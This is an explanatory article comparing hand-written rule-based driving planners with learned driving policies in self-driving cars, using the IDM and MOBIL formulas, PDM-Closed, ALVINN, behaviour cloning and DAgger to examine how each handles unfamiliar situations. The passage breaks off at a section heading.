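# Rule-Based Driving Models and Learned Driving Policies: Unfamiliar Situations and the Role of Experimentation

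## What is the difference between writing driving rules and learning to drive?

A self-driving car steers, accelerates and brakes with little or no help from a person. Its software turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into those actions many times a second. Engineers can produce this software in two broad ways. They can write the driving behaviour down as formulas, conditions and priorities, or they can set up a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and use a training procedure to tune them on recorded driving or on practice until the function drives acceptably. Most systems in service mix the two. The difference matters most when the car meets something its makers did not foresee.

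Self-driving software usually works in four stages. Perception turns raw sensor readings into a description of the scene, including the positions of vehicles and kerbs and the car's own position in its lane. Prediction estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. The planner decides where the car goes next and how fast, and control works the steering, throttle and brakes to follow that plan. In a rule-based planner, engineers write the behaviour. A learned policy maps observations to driving actions using parameters learned from data or experience. It may replace only the planner, or it may replace all four stages, from camera image to steering angle.

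### The early vehicles

Ernst Dickmanns's group at the Bundeswehr University in Munich built some of the best-known engineered cars. In *The development of machine vision for road vehicles in the last decade*, Dickmanns (2002) reports that the test vehicle VaMoRs drove itself along more than 20 km of empty Autobahn in 1987, at up to 96 km/h, the fastest its engine allowed. By October 1994, the group's Mercedes sedan, VaMP, was driving in normal three-lane traffic near Paris at up to 130 km/h. The method came from control engineering. The software used equations for how vehicles move to predict where lane edges and other cars should appear in the next camera image, then corrected its estimates using the difference between prediction and measurement. The cars' responses to the scene were, in Dickmanns's phrase, "rigidly fixed in software code". On a 1995 trip from Munich to Denmark and back,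 VaMP averaged about 9 km between human interventions. The places where the safety driver had to take over included construction areas that nobody had modelled.

Dean Pomerleau, at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, used learning instead of hand-written rules. His 1988 paper, *ALVINN*, described a small neural network (layers of simple units, each adding up weighted inputs) that steered a converted Chevrolet van. The network took in 960 brightness values from a camera, 256 distance values from a laser range finder and one feedback value. These passed through 29 intermediate units to 45 output units representing steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The van steered in the direction of the most active output unit. Training took half an hour, while other groups at the university had needed many months of programming and tuning to reach similar performance. Pomerleau attributed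 the difference to "the data, not the programmer" picking out the image features that mattered.

The engineered cars were still well ahead in the 1990s. In *Vehicles Capable of Dynamic Vision* (1997), Dickmanns pointed out that neural networks so far controlled either steering or speed, while a human controlled the other. They also used only about 1,000 pixels per image, compared with 80,000 for his own method. Five years later, Dickmanns thought neural networks had disappeared from lane recognition altogether. In the same paper, though, he expected learning to be essential in the long run, because developers should not have to program in everything a car needs to know.

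The Urban Challenge was a major demonstration of hand-written driving rules. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the race in November 2007 on a former air force base in California. The cars had to obey the state's driver handbook while sharing the roads with each other and about 50 human-driven vehicles. Eleven cars reached the final, six finished the 85 km course, and three of those did so without human intervention. Boss, a modified Chevrolet Tahoe from Carnegie Mellon, General Motors and other partners, won by about 19 minutes. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) describes Boss's rules in enough detail to show what a rule-based planner does from second to second. It also notes that real cities add pedestrians, traffic lights, varied weather and dense traffic.

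### A van in the lane

Suppose a delivery van has stopped in the car's lane on a two-way street while another car approaches from the opposite direction.

A rule-based planner handles this with explicit quantities. Suppose pulling out, passing the van and returning takes 7 seconds, and the engineers want 1 second to spare. An oncoming car 120 metres from the van, travelling at 13 metres per second (about 47 km/h), arrives in 9.2 seconds, which is more than 8, so the planner pulls out. At 90 metres the oncoming car arrives in 6.9 seconds, and the planner waits. These numbers are invented, but Boss applied the same kind of test when it crossed traffic at intersections. It divided each approaching vehicle's distance by a pessimistic estimate of its speed. Boss moved only after the result had exceeded, for a full second, the time needed for the manoeuvre plus allowances for system delay and spacing.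 To pass a stopped vehicle on a two-way road, Boss first stopped and then chose the nearest usable gap, to minimise its time in the wrong lane.

The engineers also wrote rules for what to do when the normal ones failed. If Boss made less than 10 metres of progress in 90 seconds, it began a fixed sequence of recovery moves: aim for points 20, 30 and 40 metres ahead, then reverse 10 metres to get a different view of the obstruction, then try again, and finally turn round.

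All of this depends on what the perception system supplies. Boss counted an object as a vehicle if it was in a lane or parking lot and had moved recently, so it waited as long behind a barrel as behind a stopped car while it tried to tell them apart. A human driver would glance at the van, see someone carrying parcels, and conclude that the van was not about to leave. Boss's rules could not use that fact because its description of the scene did not include it.

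A learned policy passes the pixels, or a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds, through layers of multiplication and addition to produce a steering angle or a path, without any written comparison of 9.2 with 8. If the drivers in its training recordings usually pulled out in similar scenes, it will probably output a path around the van. Some of those drivers will have waited, however, and a mixture of pulling out and waiting can be a bad response even when either would be sensible. Pomerleau found a similar problem at forks in the road, where the network could favour two widely different directions, one for each branch, and the steering command often oscillated between them.

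A learned policy produces an output for every scene, even one unlike anything in its training, whereas a rule-based planner can stop when none of its rules apply. Unless engineers add a separate check, nothing marks the policy's output for an unfamiliar scene as a guess.

### How a policy learns, and how engineers test it

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce recorded human driving. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats the recording as a list of pairs: an observation $o_t$ and the action $a_t$ that the human took at that moment. Training searches for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise

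$$\sum_t \ell\big(\pi_\theta(o_t),\, a_t\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as its action departs from the human's. Reinforcement learning has no recording to match. The policy acts, a formula gives it a reward $r_t$ at each step (so much for progress, a large deduction for a collision), and training adjusts $\theta$ to increase the expected total, $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t r_t\big]$. In behaviour cloning the observations come from a human's drive, so they show the situations that a competent driver gets into. In reinforcement learning they follow from the policy's own actions, mistakes included. People still write down judgements in reinforcement learning, but they write them into the reward and leave the behaviour open.

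ALVINN's first version did not quite fit either definition. Its training images came from a road simulator, and for each image the program computed the correct answer, the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road 7 metres ahead. ALVINN began learning from human driving two years later. Pomerleau (1990), in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, reported that the network could learn to steer from less than five minutes of a person's driving, on paved and unpaved roads and at up to 20 miles per hour.

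The 1988 paper also includes early examples of the two kinds of test that provide most of the later evidence. An open-loop test compares a planned path with what a human did, without carrying out the plan. Pomerleau's test on simulated images was open-loop, but used a computed curve instead of a human's driving for comparison. After 40 passes through 1,200 training images, the network came within two steering units of the right answer on about 90% of new images. In a closed-loop test, the planner's actions take effect and change what it meets next. ALVINN passed a modest closed-loop test when it drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, at half a metre per second, in sunny autumn weather. A policy can do well on an open-loop test and badly on a closed-loop one, because small steering errors can compound when they affect where the car goes next.

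Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy trained on and those it meets in use. Pomerleau's ALVINN network shows why this matters. Its intermediate units became templates for whole roads when he trained it on roads of a single width, but a typical unit detected just one edge of the road when he varied the width. Both versions worked for the roads they were trained on, but a template for a narrow road is a poor guide to a wide one.

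### Four kinds of unfamiliar situation

A situation is unfamiliar if the rules do not cover it or the training experience does not represent it. This definition includes at least four different problems, and a system may handle one but fail at another.

The most common kind of unfamiliar situation is probably a new combination of familiar things. During qualifying for the Urban Challenge, Boss came up behind two cars parked at the edge of the road. They did not stick out far enough for the perception system to classify them as stopped vehicles, but they stuck out too far for the motion planner, with its cautious settings, to find a way past within the lane. The team was familiar with both parked cars and lane-keeping, but its rules for them did not cover this scene. A bug in the recovery routine then sent Boss backwards.

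New objects are harder for perception than for planning. A rule against driving into occupied space applies even when the car can't identify the object, so it can keep the car from hitting a sofa that has fallen off a lorry. But the same rule gets in the way when perception mistakes something harmless for an obstacle. In another qualifying run, Boss backed off a kerb, raised a cloud of dust, and treated the dust as a solid obstacle for about a minute.

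Other road users can also do something new. The van driver might lean out and wave the car past, against the normal priority. Urmson and colleagues list hand gestures and eye contact among the signals a car would have to interpret to fit in with human traffic. But they also suggest that people might get used to the robots instead.

Finally, road conditions can change how the car moves. Boss chose its paths using a vehicle model with set limits on turning, acceleration and braking. If ice cuts the available braking from 7 metres per second squared to 1, the distance needed to stop from 50 km/h grows from about 14 metres to about 96, and a plan that was safe a minute earlier now makes the car hit the back of the van. A camera may not show the ice, but braking or steering reveals how much grip the car has, so here trying an action provides information that watching does not.

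### Three meanings of "adaptive"

People call driving systems adaptive in three senses, and arguments about which approach copes better with the unexpected often slide from one to another.

A driving policy can learn at three stages. Before release, developers train it, freeze its parameters and install it. Between releases, the company gathers recordings from its fleet, including the cases that went badly, then retrains the policy, tests the new version and sends it to every car. This helps the next car that meets the same situation, perhaps weeks later, but not the car that met it first. Engineers can revise written rules on the same cycle, as the Boss team did when they changed the obstacle detection after the dust cloud. In the third stage, called online adaptation, the model or policy changes while the vehicle is in use. Pomerleau's five-minute training came close to this, though a person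 was driving while the network learned.

A system with written rules can also adapt while driving. When Boss found a road blocked, it added a penalty to that route and let the penalty decay as $c = p \cdot 2^{-a/h}$, where $p$ is the starting penalty, $a$ the time since Boss last detected the blockage and $h$ the half-life. Eventually the penalty becomes small enough for the car to drive back and check whether the blockage has gone. Boss therefore updated its map of the road network during the race without having learned to drive, whereas a policy trained on millions of kilometres may not change between software releases.

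### The short case for each

An engineer can inspect the rules, find the condition that made the car pull out, and change one number in it. The Boss team had software that replayed what the car had sensed and how it had responded. Electronic Design's *Boss Collects $2 Million Paycheck In DARPA Urban Challenge* reports that this let them fix troublesome behaviours without changing the good ones. Engineers can also write rules without any recorded crashes to learn from, such as a rule that stops the car from starting an 8-second manoeuvre in a 7-second gap.

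Inspection still has limits. Urmson and colleagues knew of no formal method that could show that a whole vehicle would interact correctly with the world. They relied on a playbook of more than 250 driving events, but worried that it was too easy to build a car that passed those tests and was not robust to anything else.

The argument for learning starts from the fact that someone had to think of each of those 250 events. Human drivers creep forward to signal intent, or leave extra room beside a van whose door might open, and much of this behavior is never written into a specification. A policy can learn it from recordings without anyone having described it. In *The Bitter Lesson*, reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton (2019) makes a more general form of this argument. He claims that AI researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into their systems, that this helps at first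 and then stalls progress, and that the breakthrough comes from methods that improve with more computation, chiefly search and learning. His cases are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

Driving is not among them, and it differs importantly from the games because a Go program can lose millions of practice games without hurting anyone. The argument also applies less clearly to the dispute over planners than its supporters sometimes suggest, because Sutton counts search as well as learning among the winning methods, and Boss's motion planner used search. It generated a set of candidate paths, scored each for obstacles, smoothness and distance from the lane's centre, and followed the best one.

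The British company Wayve, founded in 2017, has built its business on learned driving. It says it trains one neural network to turn sensor data into vehicle controls, without hand-coded rules or detailed maps. In 2025 it ran test drives in more than 500 cities across Europe, North America and Japan without programming anything for individual cities. These drives are decent evidence about how the network handles new combinations of familiar streets, signs and traffic, but much weaker evidence about how it would handle ice or an object that no camera in the fleet has recorded.

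## How does a rule-based planner work, and where does it break?

A rule-based planner can be a single equation. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) takes three measurements and returns an acceleration, and a computer repeats the calculation about every tenth of a second. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing presented it in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (2000) as a way to simulate traffic jams on German motorways. They left out lane changes because the jams they studied did not depend on them. Researchers later adopted the formula as a planner for self-driving cars.

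### Following the car ahead

The acceleration is

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\,(1 - \text{speed term} - \text{gap term})$$

where the speed term is $(v/v_0)^{\delta}$, the gap term is $(s^*/s)^2$, and the desired gap is

$$s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

The car measures its own speed $v$, the gap $s$ between its front bumper and the rear of the vehicle ahead, and the closing speed $\Delta v$, which is its own speed minus the other vehicle's. Engineers choose the other values: the speed $v_0$ the car should reach on an empty road, its maximum acceleration $a$, a comfortable deceleration $b$, the time gap $T$ to the vehicle ahead, the distance $s_0$ to keep when both are standing still, and an exponent $\delta$. The exponent, usually 4, sets how sharply the acceleration fades as the car approaches $v_0$. For a "normal" driver, *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (Kesting, Treiber and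 Helbing, 2008) sets $a$ to 1.4 m/s², $b$ to 2.0 m/s², $T$ to 1.5 seconds and $s_0$ to 2 metres.

On an empty road at low speed, the bracket is close to 1 and the car accelerates at nearly $a$. The speed term cancels that acceleration as $v$ reaches $v_0$. The gap term makes the car brake when the actual gap $s$ is short compared with $s^*$.

Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.89 m/s), which is also its $v_0$, and comes up 60 metres behind a car doing 30 km/h. The closing speed is 5.56 m/s, so

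$$s^* = 2 + 13.89 \times 1.5 + \frac{13.89 \times 5.56}{2\sqrt{1.4 \times 2.0}} \approx 2 + 20.8 + 23.1 = 45.9 \text{ m}$$

The speed term equals 1, which leaves $-1.4 \times (45.9/60)^2$, or about $-0.8$ m/s², which is gentle braking. If the slower car had appeared only 40 metres ahead, the result would have been $-1.8$, and at 25 metres $-4.7$, which would throw a passenger against the seat belt. As the two speeds converge, the third part of $s^*$ shrinks to zero, and the car settles at 30 km/h about 15.5 metres behind the slower car.

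Treiber and colleagues worked out how IDM brakes for a stationary obstacle. A car at speed $v$ and distance $s$ from the obstacle needs a constant deceleration of at least $b_k = v^2/2s$ to stop in time. When the approach is fast enough for the closing-speed part of $s^*$ to dominate, IDM brakes at roughly $b_k^2/b$. With $b$ at 2 m/s², a car that needs 1 m/s² brakes at only 0.5, so the deceleration it needs rises towards $b$. A car that needs 3 m/s² brakes at 4.5, which brings the required deceleration down towards $b$. Treiber and colleagues call the model accident-free for this reason, although that holds only if the tyres can deliver whatever braking the formula returns.

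Now put the delivery van back in the lane. The car brakes smoothly and stops 2 metres behind it. At $v = 0$ the desired gap is just $s_0$, so the equation gives

$$a\left[1 - 0 - \left(\frac{2}{2}\right)^2\right] = 0$$

The car waits behind the parked van. If it had stopped 3 metres back, its calculated acceleration would be positive and it would creep forward until the gap was 2 metres. It would then wait for as long as the van stayed, without anything having malfunctioned. The equation takes a gap and two speeds, which are the same for a parked van as for the last car in a queue. They are also the same for a red light, because Kesting and colleagues represent a light at which the car must stop as a stationary "virtual" vehicle. IDM has no variable for whether the vehicle ahead will leave, so it responds to the parked van as it would to a queue that will move or a light that will change.

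### Changing lanes

A second rule can get the car out. MOBIL, short for "Minimizing Overall Braking Induced by Lane Changes", uses IDM to compare the accelerations before and after a possible lane change. It applies two tests. The safety test looks at the vehicle that would end up behind the car in the new lane and requires

$$\dot v_{\text{follow}} \ge -b_{\text{safe}}$$

where $\dot v_{\text{follow}}$ is that vehicle's acceleration after the change, as IDM predicts it, and $b_{\text{safe}}$ is about 4 m/s². The incentive test asks whether the change is worth making:

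$$\Delta a_{\text{own}} + p\,(\Delta a_{\text{new}} + \Delta a_{\text{old}}) > 0$$

The $\Delta a$ terms are the changes in acceleration for the car itself, the vehicle behind it in the new lane, and the vehicle behind it in the old lane. The "politeness factor" $p$ sets how much the other drivers count. At $p = 0$ only the car's own gain counts, and at $p = 1$ the other drivers' losses count equally. Engineers can add a constant to this test to make the car prefer the right-hand lane, as most European countries require.

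Suppose the stuck car has a second lane in its own direction, empty ahead, with one vehicle approaching from behind at 50 km/h. The car's acceleration would be 0 if it stayed put and 1.4 m/s² if it moved over, a gain of 1.4 m/s². If it pulls out when the other vehicle is 48 metres back, IDM predicts that the other driver will have to brake at just under 4 m/s², which is barely acceptable. With $p = 0$, the car takes any gap of at least that size. With $p = 1$, the other driver's braking must also stay below 1.4 m/s², which requires a gap of about 80 metres.

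All this assumes that the other driver brakes. If that driver is looking at a phone, the two vehicles collide about four and a half seconds after the car pulls out. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) saw this happen in simulation in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* They built interPlan, a set of 80 difficult scenes, by adding obstacles, pedestrians and traffic to recorded ones. Some of the added drivers were assertive and reacted to a merging car only once it was fully in their lane. IDM with MOBIL caused some collisions because vehicles behind did not brake as it predicted, and others because the steering controller swung from side to side on the way into the new lane.

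MOBIL doesn't help on the two-way street in the original example, because its tests concern vehicles travelling in the same direction and the danger in passing the van comes from an oncoming vehicle. Boss had separate rules for that manoeuvre, and a planner without such rules stays behind the van.

### Fifteen plans instead of one

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, kept IDM and built a search around it. They had tried to tune IDM for nuPlan, a simulator that recreates recorded traffic in 15-second scenes, and could not find a target speed that worked everywhere. Some values made the car drive aggressively and others left it making too little progress. Their planner, PDM-Closed, tries several and picks one each time it plans:

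1. It searches the map, which stores lanes as short linked pieces of centreline, for a chain of pieces that follows the route.
2. It forecasts the next 8 seconds by assuming that every vehicle and pedestrian will keep its present speed and direction.
3. It runs IDM with target speeds of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of the speed limit. It does this along the centreline, along a line 1 metre to the left, and along a line 1 metre to the right, which makes 15 plans of 4 seconds each.
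4. It simulates each plan with the steering controller and a simple model of how the car moves, because a real controller drifts off the line it is supposed to follow.
5. It scores the simulated results for obeying traffic rules, making progress and keeping the ride comfortable.
6. It executes the plan with the highest score, unless that plan leads to a predicted collision within 2 seconds. In that case it makes an emergency stop.

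The whole cycle took about 91 milliseconds. PDM-Closed is a real improvement on IDM, another rule-based planner, because it compares several possible futures instead of reacting to the present gap. In tests that removed one part at a time, removing the forecasts hurt performance most, even though the forecasts are crude.

Suppose a lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car is 1.9 metres wide, which leaves 0.8 metres on either side when the car is centred. A van parked half on the pavement sticks 1.2 metres into the lane. The centred plans all end behind the van, but a plan that runs 1 metre to the left clears it by 0.6 metres and makes more progress, so the planner chooses it. If the van stands fully in the lane and takes up 2 metres of it, even the leftmost plan hits its rear corner. None of PDM-Closed's fifteen plans goes more than 1 metre to the left, so the car stops.

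The interPlan tests produced much the same pattern.

| Scene | What PDM-Closed did |
|---|---|
| Parked vehicle that leaves room to squeeze past | Usually got past on an offset line |
| Construction zone | Got past some of the obstacles |
| Parked vehicle that has to be overtaken in the oncoming lane | Got past in the easiest of 10 scenes, which had no oncoming traffic |
| Crashed vehicles blocking the lane | Stopped behind them |
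| Route that requires a lane change | Stayed in its lane and never reached the right one, but hit nobody |
| Pedestrian stepping out, for example at a bus stop | Could not avoid a collision in two scenes; in another, swerved past the pedestrians at speed |

The search can find a solution if one lies within a metre of the centreline. Engineers could add more plans, but each one adds risks. Dauner and colleagues report that attempted lane changes often ended in collisions while the car was between lanes, and their planner does not change lanes.

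In the pedestrian scenes, by contrast, the planner had good options but chose badly or too late. Plain IDM did better in these scenes. Hallgarten and colleagues attribute the planner's failures to the short horizon over which PDM-Closed compares speeds, which they give as 2 seconds (Dauner and colleagues describe simulated plans of 4 seconds and a collision check of 2). The constant-velocity forecasts probably contributed too, because they predict that someone standing at a bus stop will stay on the pavement for the full 8 seconds.

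### Where the brittleness comes from

The most obvious weakness of written rules is that they don't cover situations nobody wrote a rule for. IDM comes from the study of motorway jams, where a stationary vehicle is nearly always waiting for the one in front of it. That assumption is sensible in a jam, but it doesn't hold for a parked van, and still less for crashed vehicles. To get past an accident, a driver has to work out from the vehicles' odd angles and touching bumpers that they have collided and will not move off.

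An engineer who finds such a gap can add a rule to fill it, but the new rule may conflict with an old one. For example, a car may be required to stay out of the oncoming lane and also to reach its destination. It can usually do both, but when a van blocks its lane it can do only one, and someone must have decided in advance which rule takes priority. Hallgarten and colleagues met the same conflict in their scoring. nuPlan penalises driving against the direction of traffic, so they had to switch that penalty off in the overtaking and accident scenes, where there was no other way past. PDM-Closed settles such conflicts through its scores, which makes its priorities easy to read, but those priorities can still be wrong, as when the car swerved past the pedestrians instead of waiting for them.

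The numbers that engineers set by hand also cause problems. In an example from Kesting and colleagues, a car is approaching a traffic light at 50 km/h when the light turns amber 50 metres ahead. IDM would have to begin braking at about 3.6 m/s². The car drives on if the engineers have set the safe braking limit at 2 m/s², but stops if they have set it at 4 m/s². Either limit is reasonable on some roads and wrong on others.

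Parameter values that work well in normal driving can give absurd results outside it. When a car doing 100 km/h enters a zone where its desired speed $v_0$ is 50 km/h, the speed term becomes $2^4 = 16$ and the formula gives an acceleration of $-15a$. With $a$ at 1.4 m/s², the car would brake at 21 m/s², which is more than twice the acceleration of gravity and far beyond what ordinary tyres can do. Once Kesting and colleagues noticed this, they could easily fix it by replacing that part of the equation for cars above their desired speed, which reduces the braking in this example to about 1.9 m/s².

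The assumptions about other drivers are harder to find, because they are often built into a prediction rather than written down as rules. MOBIL assumes that the driver behind will brake as IDM would. PDM-Closed assumes that nobody else will speed up, slow down or turn in the next 8 seconds, whatever the planner's car does. These approximations are reasonable most of the time. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for safe distances, at least makes such assumptions explicit parameters that people can debate.

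### McCarthy's account of brittle programs

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, described most of this long before anyone ran IDM in a car. He was writing about expert systems, programs that apply large collections of if-then rules taken from human specialists. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), he called them "brittle" because they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually do not recognise their own limits.

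His main example was MYCIN, which advised doctors on bacterial infections. Used as intended, it scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists. Its rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, infection sites, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. If a user told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died long before that, because cholera kills through loss of fluid and MYCIN had no rule for fluid loss.

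IDM behind the van fails in the same way. It controls the gap but has no variable for the thing that matters. Tuning can't fix this, because at $v = 0$ and $s = s_0$ the acceleration is zero for every positive value of the parameters. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which learned the best values for its own parameters, had the same limitation. In the discussion printed with *Common Sense Reasoning*, a later part of McCarthy's lecture, McCarthy says that some of the behaviour Samuel wanted did not correspond to any setting of those parameters. A system has to be able to represent a behaviour before anyone can program it or train it to behave that way.

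McCarthy complained that MYCIN recommended treatments without predicting their effects. PDM-Closed partly meets this criticism by predicting where each plan will take the car. But *Common Sense Knowledge*, another part of the 1984 lecture, also lists other people's beliefs, goals and intentions among the missing knowledge, and a constant-velocity forecast includes none of these. McCarthy also doubted that if-then rules could properly represent everyday facts, because such a rule ties a fact to a single use. A human driver who realises that the van is making a delivery can use that fact to decide to pass, to leave room for a door, and to expect someone to walk out from behind it with a parcel. A rule such as "if a vehicle has been stationary for 30 seconds, go round it" covers only the decision to pass.

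That rule also has exceptions. At a long red light it would send the car past the whole queue, so it needs a condition about traffic lights. It also needs conditions about level crossings, school buses and a police officer holding up a hand. McCarthy called this the qualification problem. In his example, a plan to cross a river in a rowing boat works only if the oars are present, the rowlocks are unbroken and the two fit each other. However long the list gets, someone can think of another condition.

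People manage without the list by acting on what they know and changing their minds when they learn more. A driver behind a stopped van first waits, then sees that its hazard lights are on and decides to pass, then sees a red light beyond it and waits again. In ordinary deductive logic, a new fact never cancels an old conclusion, so McCarthy (1980), in *Circumscription*, proposed a formal method of reasoning that allows it. The program treats the exceptions it has listed as the only ones. McCarthy described the resulting conclusions as conjectures and suggested that a program designed to be cautious might look for further facts before acting on them. The method lets engineers add exceptions without rewriting the old rules, but it can't supply an exception that nobody has thought of.

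### Why a rule can work in a place nobody has recorded

Rules can still work when a car goes somewhere new. IDM contains no street data or driving examples, so it works the same way in Munich and in a village that no survey car has visited, provided the car can measure the gap to the vehicle ahead and both vehicles' speeds. Treiber and colleagues reproduced several kinds of traffic jam from different German motorways by changing only the time gap $T$, which is good evidence that the formula captures something general about following another vehicle.

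Dauner and colleagues make the same argument about planners. In their closed-loop tests, plain IDM beat every learned planner they tried, although research on learned driving often starts from the claim that rules generalise poorly. A rule generalises to a new situation when its inputs include the facts that matter there. Following an unknown vehicle on an unknown road meets that condition, but getting past a broken-down vehicle does not, even on a road the car drives every day.

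Their evidence supports a narrower claim than "rule-based planning generalizes", the heading of one of their findings. The planner received exact object positions and a detailed map, which a car on the road may not have. The team acknowledges that it did not test the planner on unseen towns or new types of scene. The simulated traffic was also a weak test of the planner's assumptions. In one version of the simulation, the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements whatever the car did, and in the other they followed IDM themselves. Neither version included drivers who sped up to close the gap when they saw the car pulling out, as some will in a real city.

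### Stopping and colliding

A rule-based planner can fail by stopping unnecessarily or by going when it should stop, and many benchmark scores don't distinguish between these failures. In the interPlan scenes with an obstacle to pass, a car scores zero whether it gets stuck behind the obstacle or causes a collision.

Stopping is usually the less harmful failure. A car stuck behind a van annoys the people behind it, but a passenger or remote operator has time to resolve the problem. Stopping is also easy to detect. Boss's 90-second timer needed only a clock and a measure of distance travelled. Still, a stationary car can block an ambulance or a railway line, and stopping safely may involve a further manoeuvre that causes harm. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged an injured pedestrian while pulling over.

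Collisions tend to happen when a rule applies but gives the wrong answer. MYCIN could fail in this way as well as through missing knowledge. When a doctor typed in a bacterium that was missing from its database, it replied "unrecognized response", and the doctor knew to look elsewhere. For cholera, it found a matching rule and gave advice that would have left the patient to die. McCarthy could rely on the doctor to notice that the patient also needed treatment for fluid loss. A driver can likewise catch a cruise-control system's mistakes, but a driverless car has nobody to do this. A planner that stops when no rule applies is therefore protected only when it can detect that a rule is missing. When MOBIL accepts a 48-metre gap in front of a distracted driver, it does not detect that its rules are missing anything.

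Engineers can reduce collisions at the risk of the car getting stuck, or the reverse. In interPlan's lane-change scenes, IDM and PDM-Closed avoided collisions but never reached the lane they needed, while IDM with MOBIL reached it about half the time and collided in a fifth of the scenes. Making MOBIL more polite would probably prevent some of those collisions, because the car would wait for 80 metres of space instead of 48. In heavy traffic, a gap that long may never open, leaving the car stuck behind the van again.

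## Why does a policy copied from human driving fail outside its data?

Behaviour cloning penalises a policy when its actions differ from recorded human actions. An hour of driving sampled ten times a second provides 36,000 actions to match. For steering, the penalty is often the squared difference, so a policy that outputs 1.5 degrees where the human steered 2 degrees is penalised 0.25. When the policy chooses from a list of actions, the simplest penalty is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match.

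The trouble comes from the situations over which training averages that penalty. Cloning looks for the policy $\pi$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi^*}}\big[\ell(s, \pi)\big]$$

where $s$ is the state of the car and its surroundings, $\pi^*$ is the human expert, and $d_{\pi^*}$ is the distribution of states that the expert's driving produces. Once the policy drives, its own actions produce another distribution, $d_\pi$, and its performance depends on the average over that one. Nobody can compute this average from recordings of good drivers, because they don't contain the states that the policy's mistakes lead to.

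### From half a degree to the lane marking

Suppose the drivers in the recordings stay within 20 cm of the lane's centre on straight roads. The policy is driving the car at 50 km/h, with 0.8 metres to spare on either side.

1. A shadow across the road leads the policy to point the car half a degree too far left. On a recording, half a degree would count as a good match. On the road, the car starts to drift left at 12 cm per second.
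2. After two seconds the car is 24 cm from the centre. A human would steer back, but no recording shows a human in this position, so training never penalised the policy for doing anything else.
3. The policy outputs whatever its parameters happen to give for this view. Say that it turns the car another half degree left. The drift doubles to 24 cm per second, and the view becomes less like the recordings.
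4. A little over two seconds later, the left wheels reach the lane marking.

These numbers are invented, and a real network might well steer back, because a lane looks much the same from 24 cm off centre, but nothing in the training ensures that it will. Testing the policy on recordings that the developers set aside doesn't reveal the problem, since those recordings come from the same careful drivers. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), an experiment with a small cloned policy in the driving simulator CARLA, concludes that low error on such recordings is necessary for good driving but not sufficient.

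### How fast the errors can add up

Ross and Bagnell worked out a limit on the damage. Give each decision a cost between 0 and 1, and let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the policy and the expert choose different actions, averaged over the expert's states. Over $T$ decisions, the cloned policy's expected total cost $J(\pi)$ satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The square arises because a first mistake can come at any of the $T$ decisions and, in the worst case, every decision after it goes wrong too. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, compare this with a policy whose error rate is $\epsilon$ on the states that it reaches itself:

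$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards.

At ten decisions a second, 15 seconds of driving involves 150 decisions. With an error rate of 0.001, the extra cost is at most $150^2 \times 0.001 = 22.5$ for the cloned policy and, with $u = 1$, at most $150 \times 0.001 = 0.15$ for the other policy. If the drive lasts twice as long, these limits rise to 90 and 0.3.

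These figures are upper bounds, so the actual cost may be lower. Each decision costs at most 1, so once a drive lasts 100 seconds, $T^2\epsilon$ equals the maximum possible cost and the bound no longer rules anything out. The gap between 22.5 and 0.15 also doesn't measure a real advantage, because the two values of $\epsilon$ refer to different states. An $\epsilon$ of 0.001 is usually harder to reach on the states a policy's own mistakes produce than on those a careful human produces. Still, some problems do behave roughly as badly as the first bound allows. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem in which each prediction takes the previous one as input, and their formula for it gives about 10 expected mistakes for the same $T$ and $\epsilon$.

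The value of $u$ depends on the road. It is small if a human can correct a 24 cm drift within a second or two, but it can be as large as $T$ if one wrong action puts the car in front of a lorry, in which case the second bound is no better than the first.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues designed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to train a policy on the states it reaches itself:

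1. An expert drives, and the developers record each state and action.
2. They train a policy on these recordings.
3. The policy drives. The expert may make some of the decisions in the early rounds, so that a poor policy doesn't spend its time in states that a better one would never reach.
4. For each state the policy reached, the expert supplies the action that they would have taken.
5. The developers add these pairs to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
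6. They repeat steps 3 to 5 and keep the policy that does best in validation.

In the steering example, the policy's drift produces views from 24 cm left of centre. The expert labels them "steer right", so the next policy has examples of how to recover. Ross and colleagues prove that at least one of the resulting policies meets the $uT\epsilon$ bound plus a constant, which the figure of 0.15 leaves out. The proof assumes unlimited driving in each round, a suitable loss function and a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$. DAgger also outperformed earlier methods when learning from a human player to steer a car in a 3D racing game.

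DAgger resembles experimentation because developers let an imperfect policy act to find out where its mistakes lead. Those mistakes are harmless in a racing game, but on a public road, step 3 puts a policy known to be poor in control of a car. Developers can run that step in a simulator instead, as long as the simulated mistakes resemble real ones.

### Newer theory on long drives

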